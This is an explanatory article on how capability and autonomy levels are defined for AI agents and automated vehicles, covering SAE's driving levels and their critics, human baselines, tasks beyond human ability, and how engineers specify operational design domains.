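# Defining capability and autonomy levels for AI agents when some tasks defeat humans too

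## Levels, operating conditions and human comparison: the basic terms

Levels of capability and autonomy are named steps on the scales that engineers, regulators and researchers use to describe automated systems. These systems range from cars with driver assistance to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan a task and carry it out over many steps. Many scales describe their top level by comparison with a person. This gives little guidance on tasks where a person would fail, because a machine could match the person without completing the task. When deep floodwater covers a road, neither a skilled driver nor a self-driving car can get through, so a safe stop is the most anyone could reasonably want. When thick fog covers a runway, a pilot cannot see well enough to land but a suitable autopilot can, so a system that only matched the pilot would fail at a landing that other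 machines can make.

### Capability and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone allows it to. An AI model that can write working software has that capability even in an office that bans its use. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, apply the same rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They require only a demonstration that the system can perform the tasks, because deployment brings legal and social hurdles unrelated to ability.

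Autonomy is how much a system does without a person deciding, approving or stepping in. An agent that books a flight and reports afterwards has more autonomy than one that lists the fares and waits for the traveller to choose.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent can have high capability and low autonomy, or the reverse. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action. A much weaker one can run unattended on a simple job, such as an agent that can only call a calculator but works continuously in the background of another application. They conclude that developers can deliberately choose an agent's autonomy without changing its capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives organisations a procedure for applying this distinction, in which they rate what an agent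 can technically do on a five-level scale and separately set the level of autonomy they allow it. The capability rating informs the second decision but doesn't determine it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks on which developers score their models.

A level is a named category on a scale of capability or autonomy. Morris and colleagues, for example, define "Competent" as the capability level for systems that do at least as well as the median skilled adult. Feng and colleagues' "user as a collaborator" is an autonomy level at which the person and the agent share the planning and the work.

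### Operating conditions and fallback

Both definitions depend on conditions. The driving industry calls the conditions for which engineers design a system, such as road type, weather and speed, its operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which contains the best-known driving levels, gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles an hour. An ODD can be narrower than the system's ability, since a manufacturer may also restrict it for business reasons. Feng and colleagues specify similar conditions for the AI agent in their running example: a model that can use a computer, tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and an ordinary desktop machine that the user shares with the agent.

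Fallback is the response when a system can no longer carry on with its task. In one of SAE's examples, a car that drives itself in freeway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene and alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes over and steers around it. In another, the vehicle has no driver to alert, so it switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. SAE treats driving and fallback as distinct functions because a system that can perform one may not be able to perform the other.

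The same separation appears in AI. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email and computer files, describes Mirsky's L0 to L5 scale. An agent reaches L3 only if it can detect that a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a human before things go wrong. Getting stuck and waiting does not count. The study places its agents at L2 because they could send email and run commands but could not reliably detect when to defer to their owners.

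### The person in the comparison

The reference human is the real or modelled person a system is compared with. SAE uses a "typically skilled human driver". Morris and colleagues use adults who already have the relevant skill, so they compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. They point out that an older description of AGI, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, does not specify which tasks or which people.

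The choice of comparison group can greatly change a result. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A mediocre Welsh translation program would outrank nearly everyone in such a sample, because most of them know no Welsh, but it might come last among professional Welsh translators.

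A human baseline is measured human performance on the same task the AI system is given, under stated time, tools and pay. Burnell and colleagues want the people to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools as the AI system. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at the AI evaluation organisation METR collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. Their attempts covered 148 of the study's 169 tasks, and the researchers estimated how long a person would need for the other 21.

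Few tests come with that much detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that handle images and text. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, and only one of the 49 states a time limit for participants. This matters because people who have too little time, poor tools or no reason to try hard will score below their ability, making the model look better than it should. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, warns that an artificially low baseline can lead developers to overstate a model's risk. At a minimum, it requires them to report how long participants had and what resources they could use.

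### Three classes of task

People can do some tasks, such as driving across a town in the rain. A beyond-human task is one that no person can do under the stated conditions but a machine might, like the landing in fog. An impossible task is one that nothing can complete as stated, like driving an ordinary car through water deep enough to float it.

A human baseline is most useful for tasks people can do, where it shows how a machine ranks against them. For a beyond-human task, the baseline is zero. In fog too thick for any human pilot to land in, an autopilot that lands safely every time and one that crashes on every tenth approach would both outrank every pilot, so an evaluator needs another standard, such as a maximum accident rate. If the task is impossible, every system fails, so the evaluator has to compare how systems behave, such as how early a car facing an impassable flood detects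 the water and where it stops.

A change in wording can move a task from one class to another. If the task is to cross the flooded road, a boat can do it, and if the task is to bring a passenger to an address, a detour may be enough. It is also hard to know in advance whether a task that defeats everyone is beyond-human or impossible. Occasionally a proof settles the question, as with squaring the circle with straightedge and compass, which mathematicians have known to be impossible since 1882. More often there is only a record of failures, and a new machine may or may not succeed.

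For the same reason, "no human has done it yet" is a much weaker statement than "no human could". In METR's data, 272 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks failed, but a different specialist, or the same one with another week, might have succeeded. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions about a system that scores in the 99th percentile on every ability they test, because no practical sample of people is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

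A claim that no human could do a task needs a reason, such as fog hiding the runway from human eyes. It must also specify which humans it covers, what tools they have and how much time they get. A careful schoolchild with pencil and paper can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in an afternoon, but nobody can do it in one second. Tools also complicate the assessment of AI systems. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, but concede that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

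### Why people write levels

The main attraction of a numbered scale is that it gives people a shared language, though it may seem crude given these complications. SAE's levels are meant, among other purposes, to provide a useful shorthand, clarify the human driver's role, and serve as a framework for specifications and technical requirements. Engineers can therefore use a level as a design target. For example, whether a car needs a backup for its steering computer depends on whether it must handle its own fallback. Morris and colleagues give similar reasons for AI levels, which they want as a common way to compare models and assess risks.

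Levels also help lawmakers decide which systems a rule covers. Some US state laws define an "autonomous" vehicle roughly as one at SAE's Level 3 or above, where the system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. SAE attaches no requirements to the levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that levels of autonomy help determine where and when AI agents need oversight. An agent that only executes a fixed workflow may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need stricter safety checks and monitoring.

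A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. For example, the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ties precautions to what a model can do. Feng and colleagues report that the company classed systems with "low-level autonomous capabilities" as posing "significantly higher risk". Such a threshold concerns only ability, so a model can cross it before anyone has given it permission to act.

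### From undersea vehicles to AI

The early scales described how people and computers divided work and did not measure whether a computer could match a person. In the 1970s undersea work was taking divers to the limits of safe depth, and no computer could yet run a vehicle there alone. As an alternative to both, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how an operator could control a distant vehicle or mechanical arm with a computer's help. Their ten levels differ in whether the human or the computer performs functions such as selecting, approving and starting an action. In the 1990s Endsley and Kaber wrote another ten-level scale, intended for air traffic control, piloting, advanced manufacturing and remote operation. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*,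 describe each level by who performs each of four functions. In the table, "both" means that the person and the computer share the function.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting an option | Implementing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
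| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

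Endsley and Kaber (1999) wanted to keep operators involved, because people who only watch a machine tend to miss its failures and lose the skill to take over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, they tested the levels on thirty people in a simulated control task. Participants benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen actions, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, participants who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

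Other industries wrote scales to suit their own equipment, as the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) notes. Two sets of driving levels appeared in 2013, one from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and one from an expert group at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. The highest German level described a car that detects the limits of its own system and brings itself to a safer state. Stayton and Stilgoe, in *Technology and Society*, recount that SAE largely adopted the German levels in 2014 and added a higher one for a car that can handle all the conditions a human driver can. In 2023, Morris and colleagues used the driving levels as a precedent for their AI levels, but replaced the driver with percentiles of skilled adults as the standard of comparison. In 2025, Feng and colleagues returned to the older question of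 how to divide tasks between person and machine, and named their five levels after the user's role, from operator to observer.

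## The top driving-automation level and its critics

SAE International, an engineering body, first published its driving-automation levels in January 2014 as standard J3016 and revised them in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The levels apply to individual features, such as automated parking or freeway cruising, so one car can have features at different levels. Streetsblog's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) describes a hypothetical car whose driver may sleep on the highway, where a Level 4 feature is running, but has to wake up and drive on local streets.

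In the 2021 edition, a feature's level depends on who performs each part of the driving and on whether the feature has a limited operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions its engineers designed it for.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
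| 2. Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4. High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5. Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does when it keeps a gap to the car ahead. A Level 2 feature controls both. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat can stop watching the road but must respond when the system signals for help or when there is an obvious fault, such as a failed tyre. At Level 4, that person becomes a passenger, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself whenever necessary. Some Level 3 features can also pull over if there is a clear shoulder, but SAE International classes them as Level 3 because they can't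 do it in every case. Brooke and Visnic's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* lists a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 among the main changes made in 2021.

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the last column, so the meaning of Level 5 depends entirely on what "unlimited" covers. SAE has explained the term since 2014 by comparing the system to a human driver, though the driver used in the comparison has changed.

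### Which human driver?

In 2014 a Level 5 system had to cope with "all roadway and environmental conditions that can be managed by a human driver", according to the summary table in SAE International's *Automated Driving*. The definition did not specify what kind of driver, and a rally champion and a nervous learner can manage very different roads.

Two years later SAE International redefined Level 5 as the "unconditional" performance of the whole driving task and its fallback. It explained in a note that "unconditional" meant under "all driver-manageable on-road conditions". The comparison with a person was now in the note rather than the definition, so anyone who quoted the definition alone would be describing a car with no limits.

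By 2021 the note was more specific. SAE International now expects a Level 5 system to drive anywhere in its region of the world where "a conventional vehicle can be reasonably operated by a typically skilled human driver". "Typically skilled" sets the standard at an ordinary driver's ability, not a rally champion's. "Reasonably" adds judgement to skill, since a driver might get through a blizzard at walking pace when most people would think the trip foolish. A "conventional vehicle" is one with a driver inside it for at least part of every trip, so a Level 5 car doesn't have to cross a river just because an amphibious truck could.

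SAE's definition doesn't say how to measure typical skill, such as by a driving exam or a percentile of licensed drivers, or how large a region is. A typical driver in northern Norway copes with ice that would keep a typical driver in Florida at home, so the same car could arguably meet the definition in Florida but not in northern Norway.

Most people never see the standard's reference to a typical driver. It is missing from the one-page chart that SAE International (2021) offers for free copying, where the entry for Level 5 is that the feature "can drive the vehicle under all conditions".

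### Snow, floods and glare ice

The same note in the standard accepts that a Level 5 car might be unable to finish its trip in conditions that a driver could not manage either, such as a white-out snowstorm, flooded roads or glare ice. The 2016 edition already had this exemption, with the same three examples. When such conditions set in, the system has to perform the fallback and bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. It might pull over and wait for the weather to change. Which stops qualify became contentious once robotaxis encountered floodwater.

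This rule is sensible for impossible tasks because it doesn't penalise a car for failing to do what nothing could do, and it specifies what the car should do instead. A car would still fall short under the rule if it stopped driving in low sun, or whenever a police officer directed traffic by hand, because typical drivers handle these situations every week.

The three examples are quite different, however. A white-out defeats a driver because human eyes can't see through it, but a car with radar and a detailed map might still find its way, which would make this a beyond-human task. Deep floodwater makes the task impossible for any ordinary car. Glare ice is somewhere in between, since it limits every car, but a computer that brakes each wheel separately might keep control where a person would slide.

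SAE groups white-outs with other conditions a driver cannot manage, so a car that stops in every white-out and a car that drives through safely by radar could both be Level 5. The standard does not forbid the second car from driving on, but it has no higher level for that extra ability.

SAE International has a practical reason for defining its top level by what a human driver can do. It describes Level 5 as the mirror image of Level 0, where a person does all the driving, and points to people who are unable to drive. A Level 4 shuttle in a city centre covers only some of the journeys they need, while a Level 5 car would take them anywhere a driver could go. If the aim is to give non-drivers the same mobility as drivers, matching a typical driver is enough. Level 5 is less suitable as a general measure of what machines can do, though people often use it that way.

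### Labels that no test can establish

Under SAE International's clause 8.2, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE holds that no complete set of tests could identify the level, so testing a car against typical drivers on a wide range of roads could not establish that it had reached Level 5.

A feature designed for Level 5 therefore doesn't automatically drop to Level 4 when it encounters a road it cannot drive. A Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 during trials, even if a test driver supervises it and has to step in. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving still has the role of fallback-ready user, the person who is supposed to take over.

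An SAE level is closer to a statement about autonomy than about capability, because it is based on how much of the driving the manufacturer intends to take away from the person. This makes sense because levels are mainly meant to let people know what part they have to play, and it would be confusing if that changed after every error. It would also be impossible to test every combination of road, traffic and weather. But capability only shows in a system's performance, so a Level 5 label is weak evidence of it. One impassable road doesn't show much about whether the manufacturer has achieved its intention, and although a thousand would, SAE sets no number at which the label lapses.

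Clause 8.8 loosens Level 5 further. SAE International concedes that the requirement to drive everywhere a typical driver can might be impossible to meet literally. A system that can drive on all US roads may still count as Level 5 if a geofence, a virtual boundary that the software won't cross, keeps it out of Canada and Mexico for legal or business reasons and not because of a limit of the technology.

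This exception is reasonable, since a person without a visa for Canada may still be able to drive there, but it causes difficulty when combined with clause 8.2. Suppose a company keeps its cars out of every town with heavy snow. If the cars can't handle snow, they have a limited ODD and belong at Level 4. If the company stays out only because it expects too few customers, the cars might still qualify for Level 5. An outsider would see the same map in both cases and would have to rely on the company's account of its reasons.

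SAE International also denies that the levels form a ranking. According to clause 8.3, they are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are just names for categories. Level 4 isn't better than Level 3, and it need not be more sophisticated or arrive later. The committee rejects fractional levels such as 2.5 or 4.7 because they would blur who is supposed to do what.

This is hard to reconcile with how SAE has presented the scale. In 2014 SAE International advertised its "categorical distinctions for a step-wise progression through the levels", and the 2021 edition still mentions a step-wise progression among its improvements on the German scale. The levels are ordered by how much of the driving the system does, since each level from 1 to 5 gives it at least as much as the one before. Readers easily mistake this for an order of quality, safety or difficulty, which the levels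 don't have.

### A convoy that people may be unable to drive in

The SAE standard does contain one example of driving that may be beyond human ability. In clause 8.9, it describes a Level 4 feature that drives in a fast convoy with only small gaps between the vehicles. If the user asks to take over, the system may first steer the car out of the convoy, because human drivers may not be able to drive safely so close together.

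Within the convoy, the system may be doing something that a typically skilled driver can't, but it is still Level 4 because it works only in certain conditions and so has a limited ODD. A car that drove everywhere as well as an ordinary motorist, but could never join such a convoy, would be Level 5. SAE's summary tables give minimum abilities for each level, so a feature can exceed them, but the levels reflect only how widely a system can drive and how little it needs a person, not how well it drives.

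At lower levels, the person is the fallback, which works only if the person can do the job. In the convoy example, handing over control immediately could be more dangerous than refusing to. SAE therefore lets the system delay the handover, and the most careful way to respect the user's request is to change the task into one a human can perform.

### Two axes in one number

The convoy is an example of a more general problem, which SAE International admits in section 6. How much of the driving a system does is separate from the conditions in which it does it, and the committee calls the two "orthogonal". For simplicity, however, the taxonomy "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels".

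Driverless airport shuttles have run on enclosed tracks for decades. They are Level 4 because nobody on board has to be ready to take over, which their engineers made possible by keeping the driving conditions easy. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is rated lower because it needs a person in reserve, even though it faces a much harder technical problem.

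SAE's remedy is to require that a description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 give both its level and its ODD, a combination it calls a usage specification. "Level 4" alone is therefore incomplete, and even "Level 4, at low speed, in this city centre" gives only part of the ODD. Level 5 needs no such addition because its ODD is supposedly unlimited. In 2016 SAE International wrote that Level 5 "expressly disavows" ODD limitations. The 2021 edition softens this by allowing the practical exceptions in clause 8.8.

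An earlier framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), covers robots as well as vehicles. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked on it with military and civilian agencies from 2003. Evaluators separately score the difficulty of the environment, the complexity of the mission and the system's independence from human operators. The airport shuttle would score high for independence and low for environment, while a remotely controlled robot searching a collapsed building would score roughly the opposite.

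ALFUS doesn't need a typical human as its ceiling, so a machine that works where no person could survive gets a high score for environment. However, ALFUS requires more measurement, and its results are harder to remember. Anyone who wants a single overall level still has to decide how much each score should count, which again combines the separate axes into one.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It wanted designers to set out which decisions belong to people and which to computers, and to allow for that division to change from one phase of a mission to the next. The board had found that people often misread levels, assuming that a level meant handing a complete task to a computer, that a vehicle always operated at one level, and that each level was harder to reach than the one below.

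SAE published its own levels less than two years later. It specified that levels apply to features and don't rank them, which addresses the last two of these misreadings, at least for people who read the full document.

### Conditions instead of levels

Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe made the broadest case against the SAE levels in 2020. The two social researchers had spent three years working with and interviewing developers of self-driving cars. They consider Level 5 an unattainable ideal and call the idea of an unconditional system "nonsensical". They argue that every automated system depends on its surroundings, and that a car that can navigate Phoenix could not handle the traffic of Rome or New Delhi.

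Some in the industry agreed. John Krafcik, then chief executive of the self-driving company Waymo, told conferences in 2017 that fully self-driving cars had arrived. A year later he said he wasn't sure anyone would ever reach Level 5, and that autonomy would always have "some constraint on it". The two statements are compatible if "fully self-driving" means Level 4, where a car needs no human driver within its own territory, though few people in the audience would have understood it that way.

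SAE's wording answers part of this criticism. The 2021 note refers to the car's own region, so a car built for Arizona doesn't have to cope with New Delhi. As SAE explains it, a Level 5 car only has to drive in conditions that a typical driver could reasonably handle, so it doesn't have to drive through a flood. The objection that the category makes no sense therefore seems too strong. A better objection is that nobody can look those conditions up. The maker of a Level 4 car has to decide on an ODD, which it can publish and a regulator can check, whereas Level 5 conditions are defined only by what an imaginary driver could handle.

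Stayton and Stilgoe also complain that the Level 4 label covers systems with almost nothing in common. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and slow shuttles on dedicated infrastructure away from the public at Heathrow airport were both Level 4. SAE would reply that these have different usage specifications. Stayton and Stilgoe think this leaves the most important information in a second document that most people never see.

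The committee left that detail out on purpose. Its chair, Barbara Wendling, explained in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that the committee wanted to keep J3016 at a high "Constitution" level while other SAE groups worked out more specific definitions consistent with it. Engineers have since written separate standards for describing an ODD. This is a fair way for engineers to divide the work, but it does little to help a passenger or city council that has heard only the level number.

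Stayton and Stilgoe want to replace levels with descriptions of where a system works, what infrastructure it needs and how other road users must behave for it to work. They point to railways, where automation succeeded early because engineers controlled the surroundings. London's Victoria Line has run automatically since 1968, and the Docklands Light Railway has had no drivers on board since it opened in 1987. These trains are judged by whether they work on their own tracks, not by whether they could go anywhere a skilled human could drive a train.

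The descriptions this proposal calls for are long and hard to compare. A law has to set a threshold, and "Level 3 or above" is easier to write into a statute than several pages about road markings and rainfall. But a law could use the level to decide which cars it covers and still require the description from anyone who wants to operate one.

### The person left to supervise

Other critics are more concerned with what the scale assumes about people at its lower levels. Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga, who had studied how people work with automation in aviation and military operations, focus on Level 2. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) begins with the death of Walter Huang, an engineer whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018. Tesla blamed his inattention. Canellas and Haga argue that such accidents are foreseeable, because the levels describe what the automation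 does and leave the rest to the human.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, while the driver must watch for anything it misses and take over immediately. Canellas and Haga point out that engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't keep up this kind of monitoring for long. Their attention drifts, they come to trust the machine too much, and they lose the skills they would need in an emergency. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to a member of a two-person team who never receives the instructions, has to finish the job without warning if the other member fails, and takes all the blame if it goes wrong.

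Human limits also create a problem at the lower end of the scale. A Level 5 system isn't expected to drive where a typical driver couldn't, but Level 2 requires drivers to supervise the automation, a task at which typical drivers do fail, and makes no similar allowance for them. Endsley and Kaber's earlier experiment on recovery from failures suggested the same problem.

SAE International defends J3016 as only a classification. The document defines roles according to a system's design, so a driver who neglects the road is still the driver, and it doesn't cover whether a design is safe. This describes the document correctly, but the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had adopted the SAE levels as its own categories, and Canellas and Haga mainly criticise that use. They also cite Thomas Sheridan, who helped to invent levels of automation in 1978. Forty years later, he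 wrote that such levels were never meant to prescribe design, and gave NHTSA's categories as an example of levels that don't suit their context.

In *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, keeps the SAE levels for engineers but recommends that everyone else use modes named after the driver's responsibilities. "Other safety" in the table covers duties such as buckling up children, securing cargo and dealing with the aftermath of a crash.

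| Mode | Who drives | Who ensures safe driving | Who handles other safety | Closest SAE levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Human | Human | Human | 1 and part of 2 |
| Supervised | Vehicle | Human | Human | 2 and 3 |
| Automated | Vehicle | Vehicle | Human | 4 and 5 |
| Autonomous | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle | 4 and 5, with added duties |

Koopman adds a fifth mode, road testing, for prototypes with a specially trained safety driver. This settles a dispute between SAE and its critics over how to classify such prototypes. SAE insists on the level the makers intend to reach, while Stayton and Stilgoe maintain that a prototype that needs a backup driver is operating at Level 3 at most. With a separate mode, the public learns that the car is unfinished, and the engineers can still label it with the intended level.

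Koopman's top category also covers emergencies that SAE's levels leave out, such as a battery fire or a passenger who needs help after a collision. The vehicle must detect that something is wrong, call for assistance and remain safe until help arrives. But it has to do this only within its operational design domain (ODD), whereas a Level 5 car must drive as widely as a typical driver. A robotaxi limited to one city can therefore be fully autonomous in Koopman's sense while falling far short of Level 5.

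Koopman classes Level 3 as "supervised", which SAE International would dispute. SAE says a Level 3 user doesn't have to supervise and only has to be receptive, just as people can respond to a fire alarm without having monitored it. But SAE also expects the user to notice some failures for which the system gives no alert, such as a broken suspension part. Koopman takes this to mean that the user must be ready to step in without notice and is therefore still responsible for safety. The disagreement depends on whether someone absorbed in a film would feel the fault and react in time, a question about human performance that experiments could answer better than definitions.

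Unlike SAE's levels, Koopman's rules on blame allow for human limits. In supervised mode, the driver is responsible for safety unless the vehicle does something so dangerous that a reasonable driver could not have intervened. If a car swerves towards a barrier half a second before impact, nobody should blame the driver for failing to prevent the crash.

### How people read the numbers

Many of these arguments depend on whether people understand the levels as SAE intends. The *SAE J3016 User Guide* says that descriptions of the standard are too often wrong, and that misreadings can end up in other standards and regulations. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) looked at how different groups use the levels in practice. They held a three-hour workshop in 2023 with seven experts from universities, public bodies and the car industry, and added examples from the media and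 owners' manuals.

They found that manufacturers use the levels to advertise cars and to set rough goals for new models, but leave them out of owners' manuals, which describe each system under its brand name. Policymakers use the levels to explain automation to the public, then switch to specific features and requirements when they write rules.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that people treat the levels as a ranking despite clause 8.3. Some manufacturers sell "Level 2+" systems, a label that SAE doesn't recognise and that suggests a car is nearly at Level 3. The workshop had seven volunteers, all living in Europe, so its results can't establish how common these habits are, but larger surveys indicate that the confusion is widespread. In one that Kim and colleagues cite, 92% of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car, when no Level 3 car had yet entered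 the European market.

Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that only Levels 0 and 5 were clear to consumers. Among experts, however, even the boundary between Levels 4 and 5 is open to debate, because "unconditional" driving at Level 5 doesn't mean driving anywhere on earth. Consumers may find Level 5 clear because they take "full automation" at face value.

Kim and colleagues recommend separating what a system can do, and under which conditions, from what the human has to do. For the public, they suggest a few named modes without numbers, such as assisted driving and supervised automation, with a more detailed version for experts. This is close to Koopman's solution, and its separate dimensions resemble those of ALFUS. One of the researchers works at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, whose levels SAE largely adopted in 2014. By 2021 the institute was using three named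 modes to explain automation to drivers. Kim and colleagues are still cautious about replacements. Several researchers have proposed returning to a ten-level scale from Sheridan's work, but later research found that people misinterpret it too.

### The next edition

SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are revising the 2021 text, which ISO publishes as ISO/SAE PAS 22736. They began the successor project in August 2023 under the number ISO/SAE CD TS 22736, where "CD" stands for committee draft and "TS" for technical specification. No new edition appears to have come out yet, so the 2021 definition of Level 5, based on a typically skilled driver, still applies.

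## How engineers write down the conditions a system is built for

SAE International's definition of the operational design domain (ODD) gives weather, geography, time of day and traffic as examples of conditions, but provides no checklist or format. Since 2020, standards bodies have published lists of conditions, units for measuring them and formats that software can read.

### A common checklist

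The British Standards Institution (BSI) published its checklist as PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), which sorts conditions into three groups. ISO built on this work in an international standard, ISO 34503 (2023), and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying ISO 34503.

| Group | What it covers | Sample entries |
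|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay in one place | Road type, lane width, junctions, tunnels, road surface, school zones |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, particles in the air, light and connectivity | Rain, wind, fog, height of the sun, satellite positioning |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move, including the vehicle itself | Traffic density, cyclists, animals, ambulances, the vehicle's own speed |

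A drawbridge counts as scenery, since it never leaves its location even though it opens and closes.

Engineers replace words with numbers where they can, because the meanings of the words vary. Khastgir suggests calling rain "heavy" between 7.6 and 50 millimetres an hour, "violent" up to 100 and a "cloudburst" above that. The lexicon for describing ODDs published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, also starts heavy rain at 7.6 millimetres an hour but sets no upper limit (AVSC, 2020), so its "heavy" includes what Khastgir calls violent rain and cloudbursts.

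Rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so Khastgir requires a numerical rainfall limit to include the period and area over which it applies. If the limit is for a one-minute average, a car can meet a much stronger burst while the average stays within the limit.

The level of detail also matters, because a developer who lists a broad condition accepts everything under it. An ODD that includes "rainfall" without a limit includes cloudbursts. In a 2022 draft of its standard, ISO gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, and requires its ODD to state that limit.

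AVSC recommends starting from a map. The developer first picks the roads, then records their features, such as blind turns and places that tend to flood. Next, it tests the vehicle there to find out what the vehicle should avoid, and finally writes a plain description of where and when the service runs. The consortium prefers this to listing road types because officials classify roads inconsistently, and two "minor arterials" can have little in common. However, a list of streets in one city is little help in predicting how the vehicle would perform in another.

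### A short ODD for a motorway feature

Suppose a carmaker is developing a Level 3 feature for motorways. Its limits will come partly from the sensors and partly from the vehicle. University of York's *Defining the operating environment* gives the examples of cameras that work poorly in low, bright sun and of a vehicle's stopping distance. With invented but plausible numbers, the ODD might look like this:

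| Condition | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|
| Road type | Motorways with a central barrier, except roadworks and toll plazas |
| Lanes | At least 3.5 m wide, with visible markings |
| Road surface | Dry or wet asphalt, without ice, snow or standing water |
| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm an hour, averaged over one minute |
| Visibility | At least 100 m |
| Light | Day and night |
| Own speed | Up to 100 km/h |

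Each line looks reasonable on its own, but together they allow a dangerous situation. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and can detect an obstacle only within the stated visibility. On a dry road, where it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 69 metres to stop from 100 km/h. On a wet road, where it brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 110 metres. The car can therefore stop in time in mist on a dry road, or on a wet road in clear air, but on a wet road in mist it could detect an obstacle at 100 metres and need 110 metres to stop.

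The carmaker could exclude that combination or add a rule, such as a limit of 80 km/h when the road is wet and visibility is below 150 metres. The stopping distance would then be about 73 metres. Khastgir describes a system that may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain, and tells developers to consider how conditions such as heavy rain and strong wind act together. A simple table of permitted values can easily omit these dependencies, which is one reason to write an ODD as a set of statements instead.

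No one can check every combination by hand. Ten conditions with five bands each already give almost ten million.

### Statements that software can check

OpenODD 1.0.0 (ASAM, 2025) is a format for writing down a system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is built for. ASAM, an association that sets standards for the car industry's development and testing tools, released it in April 2025. Engineers can write the same ODD as a spreadsheet, in the text format YAML or in a language for describing driving scenarios. A simulator can then select tests that fall inside the ODD, outside it or at its edge.

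An earlier concept paper from ASAM explains the reasoning behind the format and tries out two notations. In one, the rain limit in the motorway example would read roughly `UNSUITABLE motorway WHEN rain_rate > 7.6mm/hr`. The paper's sample statement defines heavy rain as more than 5 millimetres an hour with drops over a millimetre wide, so some rain that meets this definition would be moderate on the British scale. The difference is harmless in a file that contains the definition, but it could mislead someone who sees only the word "heavy".

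ASAM wants every situation to be either inside or outside the ODD. Whoever writes the ODD must choose whether conditions it doesn't mention count as inside (permissive mode) or outside (restrictive mode). Leaving a permissive ODD blank would therefore amount to claiming that the car can handle everything in the underlying checklist, including lanes too narrow for it.

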